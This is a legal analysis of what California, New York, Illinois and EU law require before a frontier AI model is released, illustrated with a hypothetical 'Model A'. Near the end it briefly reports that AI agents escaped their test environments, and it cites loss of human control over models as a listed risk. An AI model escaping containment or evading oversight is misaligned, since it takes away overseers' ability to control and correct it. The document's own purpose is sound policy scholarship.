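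The prohibition did not contain the words "reasonable care." A developer could have taken reasonable care over its safeguards and still been unable to release its model if the remaining risk was too great.

Model A would probably still have been released through monitored servers without its weights being published, as under the April bill. It never qualified for a determination, so its developer lost nothing when the Legislature removed the determination from the bill. The removal mattered to developers whose models were weaker or easier to clear.

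### Statements, audits and penalties

The developer had to send the attorney general a statement of compliance within 30 days of first releasing the model or first using it for anything beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance. If Model A's developer had started using the model to work on its own software on March 1, the statement would have been due by March 31, even if the developer had not yet released the model to customers. The chief technology officer or a more senior officer had to sign the statement.

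The statement had to assess the critical harms that the model might reasonably cause and the risk that the developer's protocol would not prevent them. It also had to describe how the officer had checked the developer's compliance, including the materials reviewed and the tests performed. The developer then had to submit a new statement every year, but none of this required the state's approval.

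The bill would also have required an independent audit every year from January 1, 2026. The auditor would have had access to unredacted material and reported on the developer's compliance and internal controls. The developer would have had to publish the report, redacting it only to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information, and the attorney general could have requested the full version.

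From 2028, the committee's June version would have required a developer to get a certificate from an accredited auditor before releasing a model. The enrolled text dropped that condition, so an auditor might have found a serious failure only after thousands of customers had access to the model.

Penalties were narrower too. The attorney general could seek a civil penalty for a breach of the developer's safety duties only if the breach caused death, bodily harm, harm to property or theft, or constituted "an imminent risk or threat to public safety". The violation also had to occur on or after January 1, 2026. The maximum rates were still 10 and 30 percent, but they applied to the market cost of the training compute instead of all non-labor development costs.

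The June 5 text allowed courts to order a developer to stop or delete a model only in response to harm or an imminent threat, but put no such condition on civil penalties. The enrolled text instead put the condition on civil penalties and left injunctions under the ordinary rules, which, as Calvin notes, require a threat of irreparable injury. The attorney general could also seek damages, including punitive damages.

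Under these rules, a developer that skipped its assessment of a harmless model would have faced no civil penalty. If Model A's developer had published the weights despite an unreasonable risk, and nobody had yet misused them, the attorney general would have had to argue that the release itself was an imminent risk or threat to public safety. That argument would have been plausible because nobody can recall published weights, but the company could have replied that a possible attack at some unknown date is not imminent.

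The August amendments also removed the penalty of perjury for false certifications. According to Calvin, existing law on submitting false documents to public agencies would have applied instead.

### The veto

The Assembly passed the bill on August 28, 2024, and the Senate gave final approval the next day. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

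Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to the bill's choice of models. He wrote that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, while smaller, specialized ones might be equally or even more dangerous. He did not discuss the release test, the standard of care or the audits.

This is a fair criticism of a size threshold. The enrolled bill directed a state agency to update the compute threshold every year, but the agency could not have lowered the $100 million cost requirement for newly trained models. The law would not have covered a dangerous model that cost less than that to train from scratch.

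Newsom also objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of whether the system operated in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. This criticism is less convincing, because a developer cannot know in advance which customers will misuse its model. Most of Model A's customers might use it to summarize meetings, but another might try to use it to attack a water utility.

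The governor agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and thought a California-only approach might well be warranted. But he wanted any such approach to be based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. He noted that he had signed more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" in the previous 30 days. Such laws are of limited help with Model A, whose developer does not know whether the danger exists.

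Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, complained in his office's statement *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* that Newsom had faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. Those criticisms are compatible, since a law can miss some dangerous models and still burden harmless uses of others. Wiener was more persuasive in arguing that the veto left large AI companies with no binding restrictions from US policymakers, only their own unenforceable promises to monitor and reduce risks. He also said he would have welcomed the governor's input while there was still time to change the bill.

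The sponsors criticized the veto more bluntly, with Calvin calling it an "unnecessary and dangerous gamble" with public safety and Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action blaming the technology industry's influence. CalChamber thanked the governor and said that efforts to promote AI safety were critical but that this bill would have stifled innovation.

When Newsom announced the veto, he said he was working with the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li and other experts, according to Axios. Wiener said he looked forward to engaging with the governor's working group in the Legislature the following year.

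## What must a developer do before release under the enacted state laws?

California, New York and Illinois have enacted safety laws for frontier models, but none of them requires anyone to find a model safe before its developer releases it. California's SB 53, which is in force, requires a developer to publish a report by the time it releases a model. The developer can still release the model if the report discloses that testers found a danger or could not rule one out.

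From January 1, 2027, New York and Illinois will each bar a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the cost of administering the law. This is the only outright bar on release in either statute, and it has little to do with safety. The New York State Senate's amended text of 2026 and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* require the statement to give the company's names and addresses, its main owners and three contacts for officials. The agencies may require further information, but neither statute expressly lets them reject a statement because a model is dangerous.

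New York's legislature passed a release ban in June 2025, and the governor signed it that December. On a literal reading of the dates, the ban was in force for eight days in March 2026, until she signed an amendment that postponed the law and replaced its contents.

### What California requires at release

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes the law as the first state statute specifically on frontier AI safety and transparency, and reports that Newsom called it a blueprint for other states. New York and Illinois later copied most of its wording.

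The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) imposes some duties on every "frontier developer", including one that has only started training a model it intends to take past the compute threshold. Its other duties apply only to large frontier developers, which also meet the revenue test. A start-up that trains a very large model but has little revenue therefore has only the lighter duties.

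Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. The basic report gives the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses, any general restrictions on use, the developer's website and a way to contact the developer. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to fulfil its own framework. It can put all of this in a system card, a document describing a model and the tests its developer ran on it.

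If the framework of Model A's developer calls for tests of whether the model can attack infrastructure unaided, and those tests are inconclusive, the developer must say so in its summary of the results. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. "We found no evidence of a dangerous capability" might be literally true of Model A and still mislead readers, because the testers could not rule out the capability.

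The developer may redact information when necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. For example, a developer might disclose that specialists attacked a replica of a utility's network but redact which methods nearly worked.

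A large developer must also have a frontier AI framework, which will contain any real release rule. Public.Law's codified *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* lists ten subjects that the framework must cover. These include capability thresholds and mitigations, the review of both before deployment, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, and internal governance to ensure that staff carry out the framework.

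Model A's developer might set two thresholds for cyberattacks. A model would cross the first if it could break into a utility's office network without human help, and the second if it could go on from there to shut down the pumps. The framework might require account monitoring for a model past the first threshold and forbid releasing a model past the second.

Those would be the company's choices, because SB 53 doesn't specify where a threshold should be or what must happen when a model crosses it. A developer needs only to describe how it "approaches" these matters. The attorney general could seek a penalty for a framework that left out thresholds, because the developer would have failed to publish a compliant document. A threshold set so high that no model would reach it would be much harder to challenge. The Legislature wrote that safety would depend partly on developers taking "due care"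 in proportion to the foreseeable risks, but that statement is in its findings, which impose no duty by themselves.

### How a company's own rule becomes law

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. The duty to comply matters most, because the penalty section separately lists a developer's failure to comply with its own framework. If a company publishes a release rule in its framework, the attorney general can enforce that rule. This would apply even to the exclusion test that the Legislature abandoned in 2024, if a company adopted it voluntarily.

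Whether a release breaches a company's framework depends largely on the framework's wording. A court can apply "We will not release" as a rule, but the company could dispute whether "We expect not to release" forbids a release. If the framework lets the chief executive approve exceptions, a release under an approved exception does not breach it.

It is also unclear how much of the document is binding. SB 53 defines a framework as the developer's protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes human-directed cyberattacks, the danger that most worried Model A's testers. Suppose a company nevertheless promises in its framework to hold back any model that gives human hackers substantial help. The company could argue that this promise is voluntary and not legally part of the framework. The attorney general would reply that the company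 published the whole document as its framework, and that the law requires compliance with the framework as written. The attorney general's argument seems stronger to me, given the wording of the penalty section, but no court appears to have ruled on the question.

### Changing the rule

A company can also rewrite its framework. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy links the safeguards the company applies to the capabilities of its models. In February 2026, Anthropic removed from the policy a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

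SB 53 would cover such a pledge only if it was part of the company's published framework under the law. A company can keep a separate voluntary policy and change it without triggering any duty under the framework rules. If the pledge was in the framework, continuing without adequate safeguards would have been a violation until the company removed the pledge, and lawful after that.

The company would have had to publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days of a material change. SB 53 sets no standard for the justification, so "our competitors have not paused" would apparently be enough. The law also doesn't require the company to get an official's approval or to wait before acting under the modified framework.

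Because a developer has 30 days to publish a changed framework, Model A's developer might delete its strict release rule on March 1, release the model on March 2 and publish the new framework on March 31. Until then, its website would still show the old rule. The developer could argue that the law expressly allows 30 days. The attorney general could answer that a framework takes effect only when published, so the old version was still binding on March 2, or that leaving the old rule on the website was materially misleading.

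The transparency report makes this maneuver harder to hide, because the developer must summarize at release the steps it took to fulfil its framework. The developer must also describe in the framework how it revises the document, including any criteria that trigger updates. If the framework requires board approval for changes, an executive who changes the release rule without that approval has arguably violated the framework. A later change also doesn't excuse an earlier breach. If the developer had released Model A on February 27 and rewritten the rule on March 1, the release would still have been a violation.

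So the company's rule binds it only until the company changes the rule. But SB 53 requires the company to make that change before it acts differently, and then to explain the change publicly.

### New York's release ban and its removal

The New York State Senate's text of June 2025 went much further. Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer had to implement a written safety and security protocol, publish a redacted copy, and record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. It also had to "implement appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm". A separate subdivision prohibited deployment that "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm".

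Even this text did not require a favourable finding. The protocol had to describe how the developer would test for an unreasonable risk, but an inconclusive test did not by itself stop a release. The developer had to judge whether the remaining risk was unreasonable, much as it would have under the final SB 1047. The attorney general could challenge that judgement in court.

The 2025 text would have covered Model A because its compute cost $280 million, above the $100 million minimum. But the ban might not have applied to the danger its testers identified. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or through criminal conduct by a model acting "with no meaningful human intervention". That conduct could include aiding and abetting a crime, so a lawyer could have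 argued that the ban covered a model helping a hacker. But a hacker who types the requests and uses the answers is intervening meaningfully. The ban would have applied more clearly if Model A could carry out a billion-dollar attack by itself.

Governor Kathy Hochul objected to the bill as drafted. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her memorandum, in which she complained of broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that she signed the bill on December 19, 2025, on the condition that lawmakers adopt agreed changes, known in New York as chapter amendments. The text she signed was therefore the June version, which still contained the ban. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal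 Preemption Debate* (2025) reproduces part of her memorandum, including an agreement to create a new office to receive incident reports.

The legislature finished passing the amendment on March 11, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and Hochul signed it on March 27. The original text was due to take effect 90 days after becoming law, a date Alston & Bird gave as March 19, so New York apparently had a release ban in force for eight days. The amendment then moved the effective date to January 1, 2027, when the new text is to replace the original.

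The replacement drops the duty to implement appropriate safeguards, the ban, the power to seek an injunction, and the attorney general's right to see the developer's protocol with only the redactions that federal law requires. It substitutes California's framework, transparency report and duty to comply.

New York's law differs in some ways from California's SB 53. It requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, while SB 53 requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" each one. A framework that promised to weigh all relevant considerations before release might satisfy California's law but not New York's. The new office within the Department of Financial Services can also make rules to implement the law and consider additional reporting or publication requirements. These powers are mainly for obtaining information and do not clearly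 let the office decide how dangerous a model may be.

Hochul had a point about specificity, because the 2025 text did not define "appropriate" or "unreasonable". The amendment gives companies a clear list of subjects to write about, but it is no more specific about how safe a model has to be, which it leaves to each company. The amended RAISE Act does not require frameworks to meet minimum standards. Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored both versions, has introduced a further bill on this. The New York State Senate's text of that bill would direct the office to adopt regulations by July 1, 2028, requiring frameworks to meet such standards.

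### Illinois and the annual audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois' SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the third state to impose safety duties on large AI developers and the first to require independent audits.

The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The disclosure statement is compulsory from that day, and a developer must renew it every year (every two years in New York). The duty to write, publish and follow a framework begins on January 1, 2028. The transparency report has no separate starting date, so it appears to be due for models released from January 1, 2027. If so, a large developer's reports in 2027 must summarize assessments carried out under a framework that Illinois does not require until 2028. Developers that already have a framework for California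 can use that one. Illinois also requires the summaries to be machine-readable, so that others can check claims about models more easily.

A large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor must have access to experts in frontier model safety and to all reasonably necessary material, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require the auditor to read sensitive material on the developer's premises and take no copies.

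The auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied with the act's framework, disclosure and audit requirements, and must describe any material deviation and the reasons for it. The report must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. DLA Piper (2026) points out that the act does not define "internal controls". An auditor might check only whether the company has named someone to approve releases, or might also check whether that person has ever refused one, which would tell the public far more.

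Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the company may still make the redactions the act permits. Another section exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from public records requests, so the legislature seems to have expected officials to obtain some, though the act does not explain how.

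This kind of audit tests whether a company keeps its promises. Suppose the framework allows Model A's release whenever the developer monitors accounts, and the developer does so. The auditor could report full compliance without considering whether monitoring would stop an attack on a water utility. If the company promised a six-week test in its framework but stopped after four, the auditor would have to report a material deviation, and the attorney general would have evidence of a violation. Under SB 53, officials have no such yearly report and may depend on an employee to tell them about a deviation.

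California does protect that employee. SB 53 prohibits retaliation against staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report to the attorney general that the company has broken the law and have reasonable cause to believe it. The people who tested Model A would probably qualify, and they would be among the first to know if executives ignored the release rule. Illinois has similar protections, but New York's amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

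### California's laws on AI auditors

California added two laws on outside review on September 9, 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) lists the first, on "independent verification organizations", as Chapter 179 of that year's statutes. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) lists the second, on the registration of AI auditors, as Chapter 178.

A news report republished by Sen. Jerry McNerney's office describes AB 1405 and SB 813 as infrastructure for a voluntary system of third-party review. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a registry of auditors. SB 813, McNerney's bill, directs California's Government Operations Agency to set up a process to qualify and regulate verification organizations, which would assess the risks of AI. In *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from his office, McNerney presents SB 813 as a response to federal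 inaction.

Earlier versions of AB 1405 and SB 813 show how the two bills were meant to work together. The California Assembly's 2025 analysis of AB 1405 defined a covered audit as one that a state statute requires an independent auditor to perform. Under that definition, the registry would have had little to do with frontier models, because SB 53 requires no audit. The Assembly's analysis of an earlier SB 813 used a wider definition, which included a check for compliance with state law and an assessment against an "advanced safety standard". A verification organization was an auditor that the agency had designated for demonstrated expertise. These definitions come from committee versions, which lawmakers could still change before the governor signed the bills.

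SB 813 adds a chapter to the Government Code and does not change SB 53's chapter of the Business and Professions Code, so a developer can release Model A in California without asking a verification organization to assess it. An assessment could still become compulsory through the developer's own framework, which SB 53 requires to describe how the developer uses third parties. If the framework promised a favourable assessment by a designated organization before every release, the developer would have to obtain one or change the framework.

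### Penalties and enforcers

| Law and status | Maximum civil penalty | Who enforces it | Court orders and private lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force) | $1 million per violation | Attorney general | No express power to halt a release; covered employees can sue over retaliation |
| New York RAISE Act, text passed in June 2025 (signed December 19, 2025; replaced) | $10 million for a first violation; $30 million for a later one | Attorney general | Injunctions and declarations available to the attorney general; no private right of action |
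| New York RAISE Act, as amended (signed March 27, 2026; effective January 1, 2027) | $1 million for a first violation; $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure statement | Attorney general; the office in the Department of Financial Services for disclosure statements | No express power to halt a release; no private right of action |
| Illinois SB 315 (signed July 6, 2026; effective January 1, 2027, with framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028) | $1 million for a first violation; $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure statement | Attorney general; the emergency management agency for disclosure statements | No express power to halt a release; no private right of action |

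Wilson Sonsini notes that California, unlike the other two states, does not expressly bar private lawsuits, though only its attorney general can recover the civil penalty. All three statutes preserve remedies under other laws, so an attorney general who wanted to stop a release might seek an injunction under those laws.

The main penalty sections in all three states apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller company that trains a model above the threshold must publish a basic transparency report and must not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it faces no fine under these sections for violating either duty.

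The fines are small for a large company. The California maximum is about 0.4 percent of what Model A's developer spent on training compute, and less than 0.2 percent of its annual revenue. The final version of SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have capped the fine for a first violation at $28 million. None of the three current statutes specifies how to count violations when a company breaks its framework by releasing a model and then keeps the model available for months. If the whole release counts as one violation, a company might accept the fine as a business expense. It would still face bad publicity, and people harmed by the model might cite the company's failure to follow its framework in a lawsuit under other law.

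New York's daily fine for operating without a disclosure statement adds up to $365,000 over a full year, in addition to any unpaid share of the administrative costs. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026) shows that the office can impose the fine only after notice and a hearing.

### Releasing Model A

If the developer released Model A in November 2026, only California's duties would apply. The developer would have to publish a framework and follow it when deciding on release. Suppose the framework allows a model with inconclusive cyber tests to run on the developer's own servers with account monitoring, but forbids publishing the weights until testers can rule out unaided attacks. The developer could then offer access through its servers if it monitored accounts and summarized the inconclusive results in its transparency report. Publishing the weights would violate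 the framework and expose the developer to a penalty of up to $1 million.

If the developer waited until February 2027 to release the model, it would also have to file disclosure statements in New York and Illinois before operating there. Its framework would have to be detailed enough to meet New York's requirements, and its transparency report would have to include machine-readable summaries for Illinois. The test results would not affect whether it could file the statements.

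By March 2028, Illinois would also require a framework and an annual audit, but the audit would not have to cover Model A before its release. The developer could release the model in March and receive the auditor's report in November. If the auditor found that the developer had never switched on the promised monitoring, customers would have been using Model A without that safeguard for eight months.

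## What must a developer decide before release in the European Union?

The EU AI Act requires the developer of a model like Model A to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks, but it doesn't specify how much risk may remain at release. Developers that sign a voluntary code of practice also promise to release a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. They send their reasons to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, but they don't need its approval.

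### What the law itself requires

Model A's training compute is above the threshold in Article 51, so the law presumes that it is a model with systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, its developer must notify the Commission. The developer must also meet the duties that apply to general-purpose models of every size. The European Commission's *Article 53* lists these duties, which include keeping technical documentation of the model's tests and their results, adopting a copyright policy, and publishing a summary of the training content. Article 53 exempts open-source models from some of the documentation duties, but the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so publishing Model A's weights would not reduce the documentation required.

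The safety duties are in *Article 55*, as reproduced by RGPD, which requires developers to evaluate their models using state-of-the-art methods. These include documented adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model cause harm. Developers must also "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level" from a model's development, release or use.

Model A's inconclusive tests are enough for the risk to count as "possible," so the developer has the duty even though nobody has proved the danger.

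The word "mitigate" is less helpful, because a developer that halves a large risk has mitigated it in the ordinary sense, even though the remaining risk might still be intolerable. The final SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would at least have prohibited release if an unreasonable risk remained. Article 55 has no such prohibition and does not specify when a developer has done enough.

The duties may also apply before any customer sees the model. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model counts as placed on the market if the developer builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. The exception for some purely internal uses does not cover models with systemic risk. If the developer's staff in Dublin start using an internal coding assistant based on Model A, the company may already have placed the model on the EU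 market.

### Identifying and analyzing the risks

The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets out the procedure that Article 55 lacks. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote the chapter as chairs and vice-chairs of expert working groups, and the Commission published it on July 10, 2025.

A signatory first writes a framework explaining how it will decide whether risks are acceptable. It must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before releasing the model. It must then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

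Before release, the signatory must carry out a full risk assessment, starting with identification. Four risks are always on the list:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents;
- humans losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

The signatory must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. For each risk it finds, it must write scenarios of how the harm might happen.

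The cyber risk expressly includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors". This covers the danger that worried Model A's testers even if a human hacker directs every step, a case that SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes.

The signatory then analyzes each risk. It gathers information from outside the model (such as records of past incidents), tests the model itself, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. The estimate need not be a number, so "probability: unlikely, impact: high" is acceptable. Independent outside evaluators must normally test the model too, unless the signatory has searched for qualified ones and found none. In that case, it must count the missing evaluation as an additional source of uncertainty.

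### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

For each of the four listed risks, the signatory must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do. At least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. For other risks, the signatory can use different criteria if tiers would be unsuitable.

Suppose Model A's developer defines two tiers for cyberattacks. A model reaches the first if it helps moderately skilled hackers break into a utility's office network, and the second if it helps them then take control of the pumps. The framework has to describe, in broad terms, the safeguards the company would need at each tier.

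Reaching a tier does not alone make the risk unacceptable. The company also has to explain how it will use the tiers to decide, and why this ensures that the risks are acceptable separately and together. A powerful model with strong safeguards can pass, whereas it could not have passed the exclusion test in the April 2024 version of SB 1047.

When the signatory applies its criteria, it must include a safety margin that allows for uncertainty: the model may become more capable after the assessment, testers may have missed some of what it can do, and users may get around the safeguards. The Code does not specify how large the margin should be.

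Tests show that Model A has reached the first tier, but they are inconclusive about the second. If the developer treated the second tier as unreached, it would have to explain why its margin for error was large enough despite the inconclusive tests. Treating the tier as reached and applying the stronger safeguards would be easier to justify. The developer would still have to assess whether those safeguards work well enough, again with a margin for error.

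A signatory may "only proceed" with developing, releasing or using a model if it determines that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they aren't, or if it can reasonably foresee that they soon won't be, the signatory must take measures to make them acceptable before proceeding. These include holding back or restricting the model as necessary, adding safeguards, and then identifying and analysing the risks again and deciding again whether they are acceptable.

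The rule therefore covers internal use and even continued training. If a company found halfway through training that its security could not protect the finished weights from theft, it might have to stop training until it had improved its security.

### A shortcut for weaker models

The Code contains a narrower version of the comparison shortcut in SB 1047's April 2024 text. A signatory can treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for a particular risk if three conditions hold. The signatory must not foresee the harm happening in a materially different way. The model must not score higher than the reference model on any relevant benchmark, within a negligible margin of error. And no known difference between the models, or any other reason, can suggest a material increase in risk.

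The reference model must either have completed the full assessment or have been on the market before the Code was published. The signatory must also know the model in detail. Under the Code, signatories are assumed to have this knowledge of their own models, but a competitor's model qualifies only if the signatory has enough information about it. Signatories can therefore rarely rely on a competitor's work, which SB 1047 might have allowed.

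The main benefit is that the signatory doesn't have to arrange outside evaluations or publish a summary of its assessment, though it still has to decide whether the risk is acceptable. If the reference model later loses its status, the signatory has six months to find another or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. SB 1047's shortcut had no express rule like this for correcting a chain of mistaken comparisons.

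The developer could not use the shortcut for Model A's cyberattack risk if the model was better at hacking than the developer's earlier models, but might still be able to use it for manipulation risk if Model A was no more persuasive than they were.

### Recording the decision

The signatory must set out its decision in a model report. The central part of the report is a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins. The report must also state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, how the signatory made the decision, and whether outsiders influenced it.

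For Model A, the developer might write that account monitoring makes the cyber risk acceptable, and that this would no longer be true if hackers could regularly avoid detection. Stating this condition would make it harder for the developer to ignore evidence that this was happening.

The report must also contain the relevant test results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and a comparison of the risk with and without safeguards. The AI Office can use these details to check whether an "inconclusive" test was a serious attempt.

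The signatory must give the AI Office the report by the time it releases the model, with no redactions except those that national security laws require. If the AI Office considers that the signatory is acting in good faith, the signatory can submit the full report up to 15 business days late. In that case, it must provide an interim report without delay, giving its reasons for proceeding and any material changes in the wider risk landscape.

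If the developer released Model A on Monday, February 1, 2027, it could therefore submit the full report as late as February 22, leaving aside public holidays. Even without a delay, the office might receive the report on the morning of the launch, because the Code has no waiting period between the report and the release.

The public sees less than the AI Office does. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. SB 53, by contrast, makes publication compulsory for large developers.

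### Who has signed, and what the others must do

In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. It listed xAI separately because xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The list did not include Meta, which rejected the Code (Outlook Business, 2025), or Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba.

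The list does not show which of the 21 signatories signed each chapter. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, signing the safety chapter is optional for companies that neither develop nor intend to develop models with systemic risk, so a small company on the list may not have made the promises described above. The largest developers presumably signed all three chapters, because the Commission notes an exception only for xAI.

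Article 55 still binds a developer that has not signed the code of practice. The developer must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses (*Article 55*, euaiact.com). Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reports that companies that decline to sign will not benefit from the legal certainty that signatories have.

However, the Code itself states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the law. A developer would be presumed to comply only if it followed a European harmonised standard, which is a technical standard adopted for use with EU law.

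If Model A's developer had not signed the Code, it would not have promised to hold back a model whose risk was unacceptable. It could argue that Article 55 requires only mitigation and that it had mitigated the risk by monitoring accounts. The Commission has confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, so it would probably compare the developer's methods with the Code's and ask why a weaker process should be enough.

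A signatory that breaks a commitment in the Code has a defence, because the Code is voluntary and the grounds for fines in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* do not include a breach of it. The Commission would have to show that the company had infringed the AI Act, whereas California can penalize a breach of the framework itself. A signatory that released a model after finding the risk unacceptable would still be in a very weak position, because its own records would be evidence that it had not adequately mitigated the risk.

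### What the Commission can do

The duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to bring older models into compliance. Articles 91, 92 and 93 of the consolidated text of July 27, 2026 set out the Commission's supervisory powers, and Article 101 provides for fines.

| Power | Conditions | What the Commission can do |
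|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | The information is necessary to assess compliance, or the scientific panel has made a substantiated request | Obtain the developer's documentation and any other necessary information |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | The information is insufficient to assess compliance, or the AI Office is investigating systemic risks at Union level | Obtain access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to test it |
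| Request for measures (Article 93) | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" | Request compliance or mitigation, or ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| Fine (Article 101) | The developer intentionally or negligently broke the rules, withheld information or access, or failed to carry out a requested measure | Fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

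A developer that refuses a "request" under Article 93 risks a fine. The maximum for Model A's developer would be at least €15 million, far above the maximum for a violation of SB 53.

Article 93 is oddly drafted. The Commission can request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, but the clause granting this power does not mention Article 55, which contains the safety duties. The Commission can request mitigation only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, but the article sets no such condition for restricting or recalling a model. On a literal reading, the Commission could request a recall without an evaluation but would need one before requesting better monitoring. A developer facing a recall would no doubt argue that starting with the harshest measure was neither necessary nor appropriate.

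The Commission can also settle a case. Before the Commission requests a measure, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer commits to mitigation measures, the Commission can make that commitment binding and close the case. For example, the developer of Model A might promise to check the identity of customers who use its security features, and the Commission could make that promise legally binding.

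None of these powers requires a developer to get a license before release. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. Article 92 doesn't rule this out, but it doesn't require developers to submit their models or wait for a result before releasing them. A developer might object that the power doesn't apply to an unreleased model, because the Act defines a provider as someone who develops a model and places it on the market. The Commission could answer that Article 55 covers risks from a model's development, which would make little sense if the article's duties began only at release.

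### How the Commission has used its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to August 24, 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. One set of requests concerned safety, security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the office.

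The Commission has not named the recipients of the safety requests. According to Mondaq, Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55.

The office titled its letters "Simple request for information", which may have misled some recipients. According to Mondaq, a company may ignore a "simple" request about an AI system, as opposed to a model. For models, Article 91 does not distinguish "simple" requests from others, and Article 101 allows fines for failing to answer, so a model developer would be unwise to treat the letter as optional.

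The Commission became more outspoken in September, after AI agents had escaped their test environments. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying on September 11 that developers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission sent formal requests to several companies after the incidents, but does not make clear whether these were in addition to the August letters. It also reports that the Commission is building secure test environments to examine advanced models itself.

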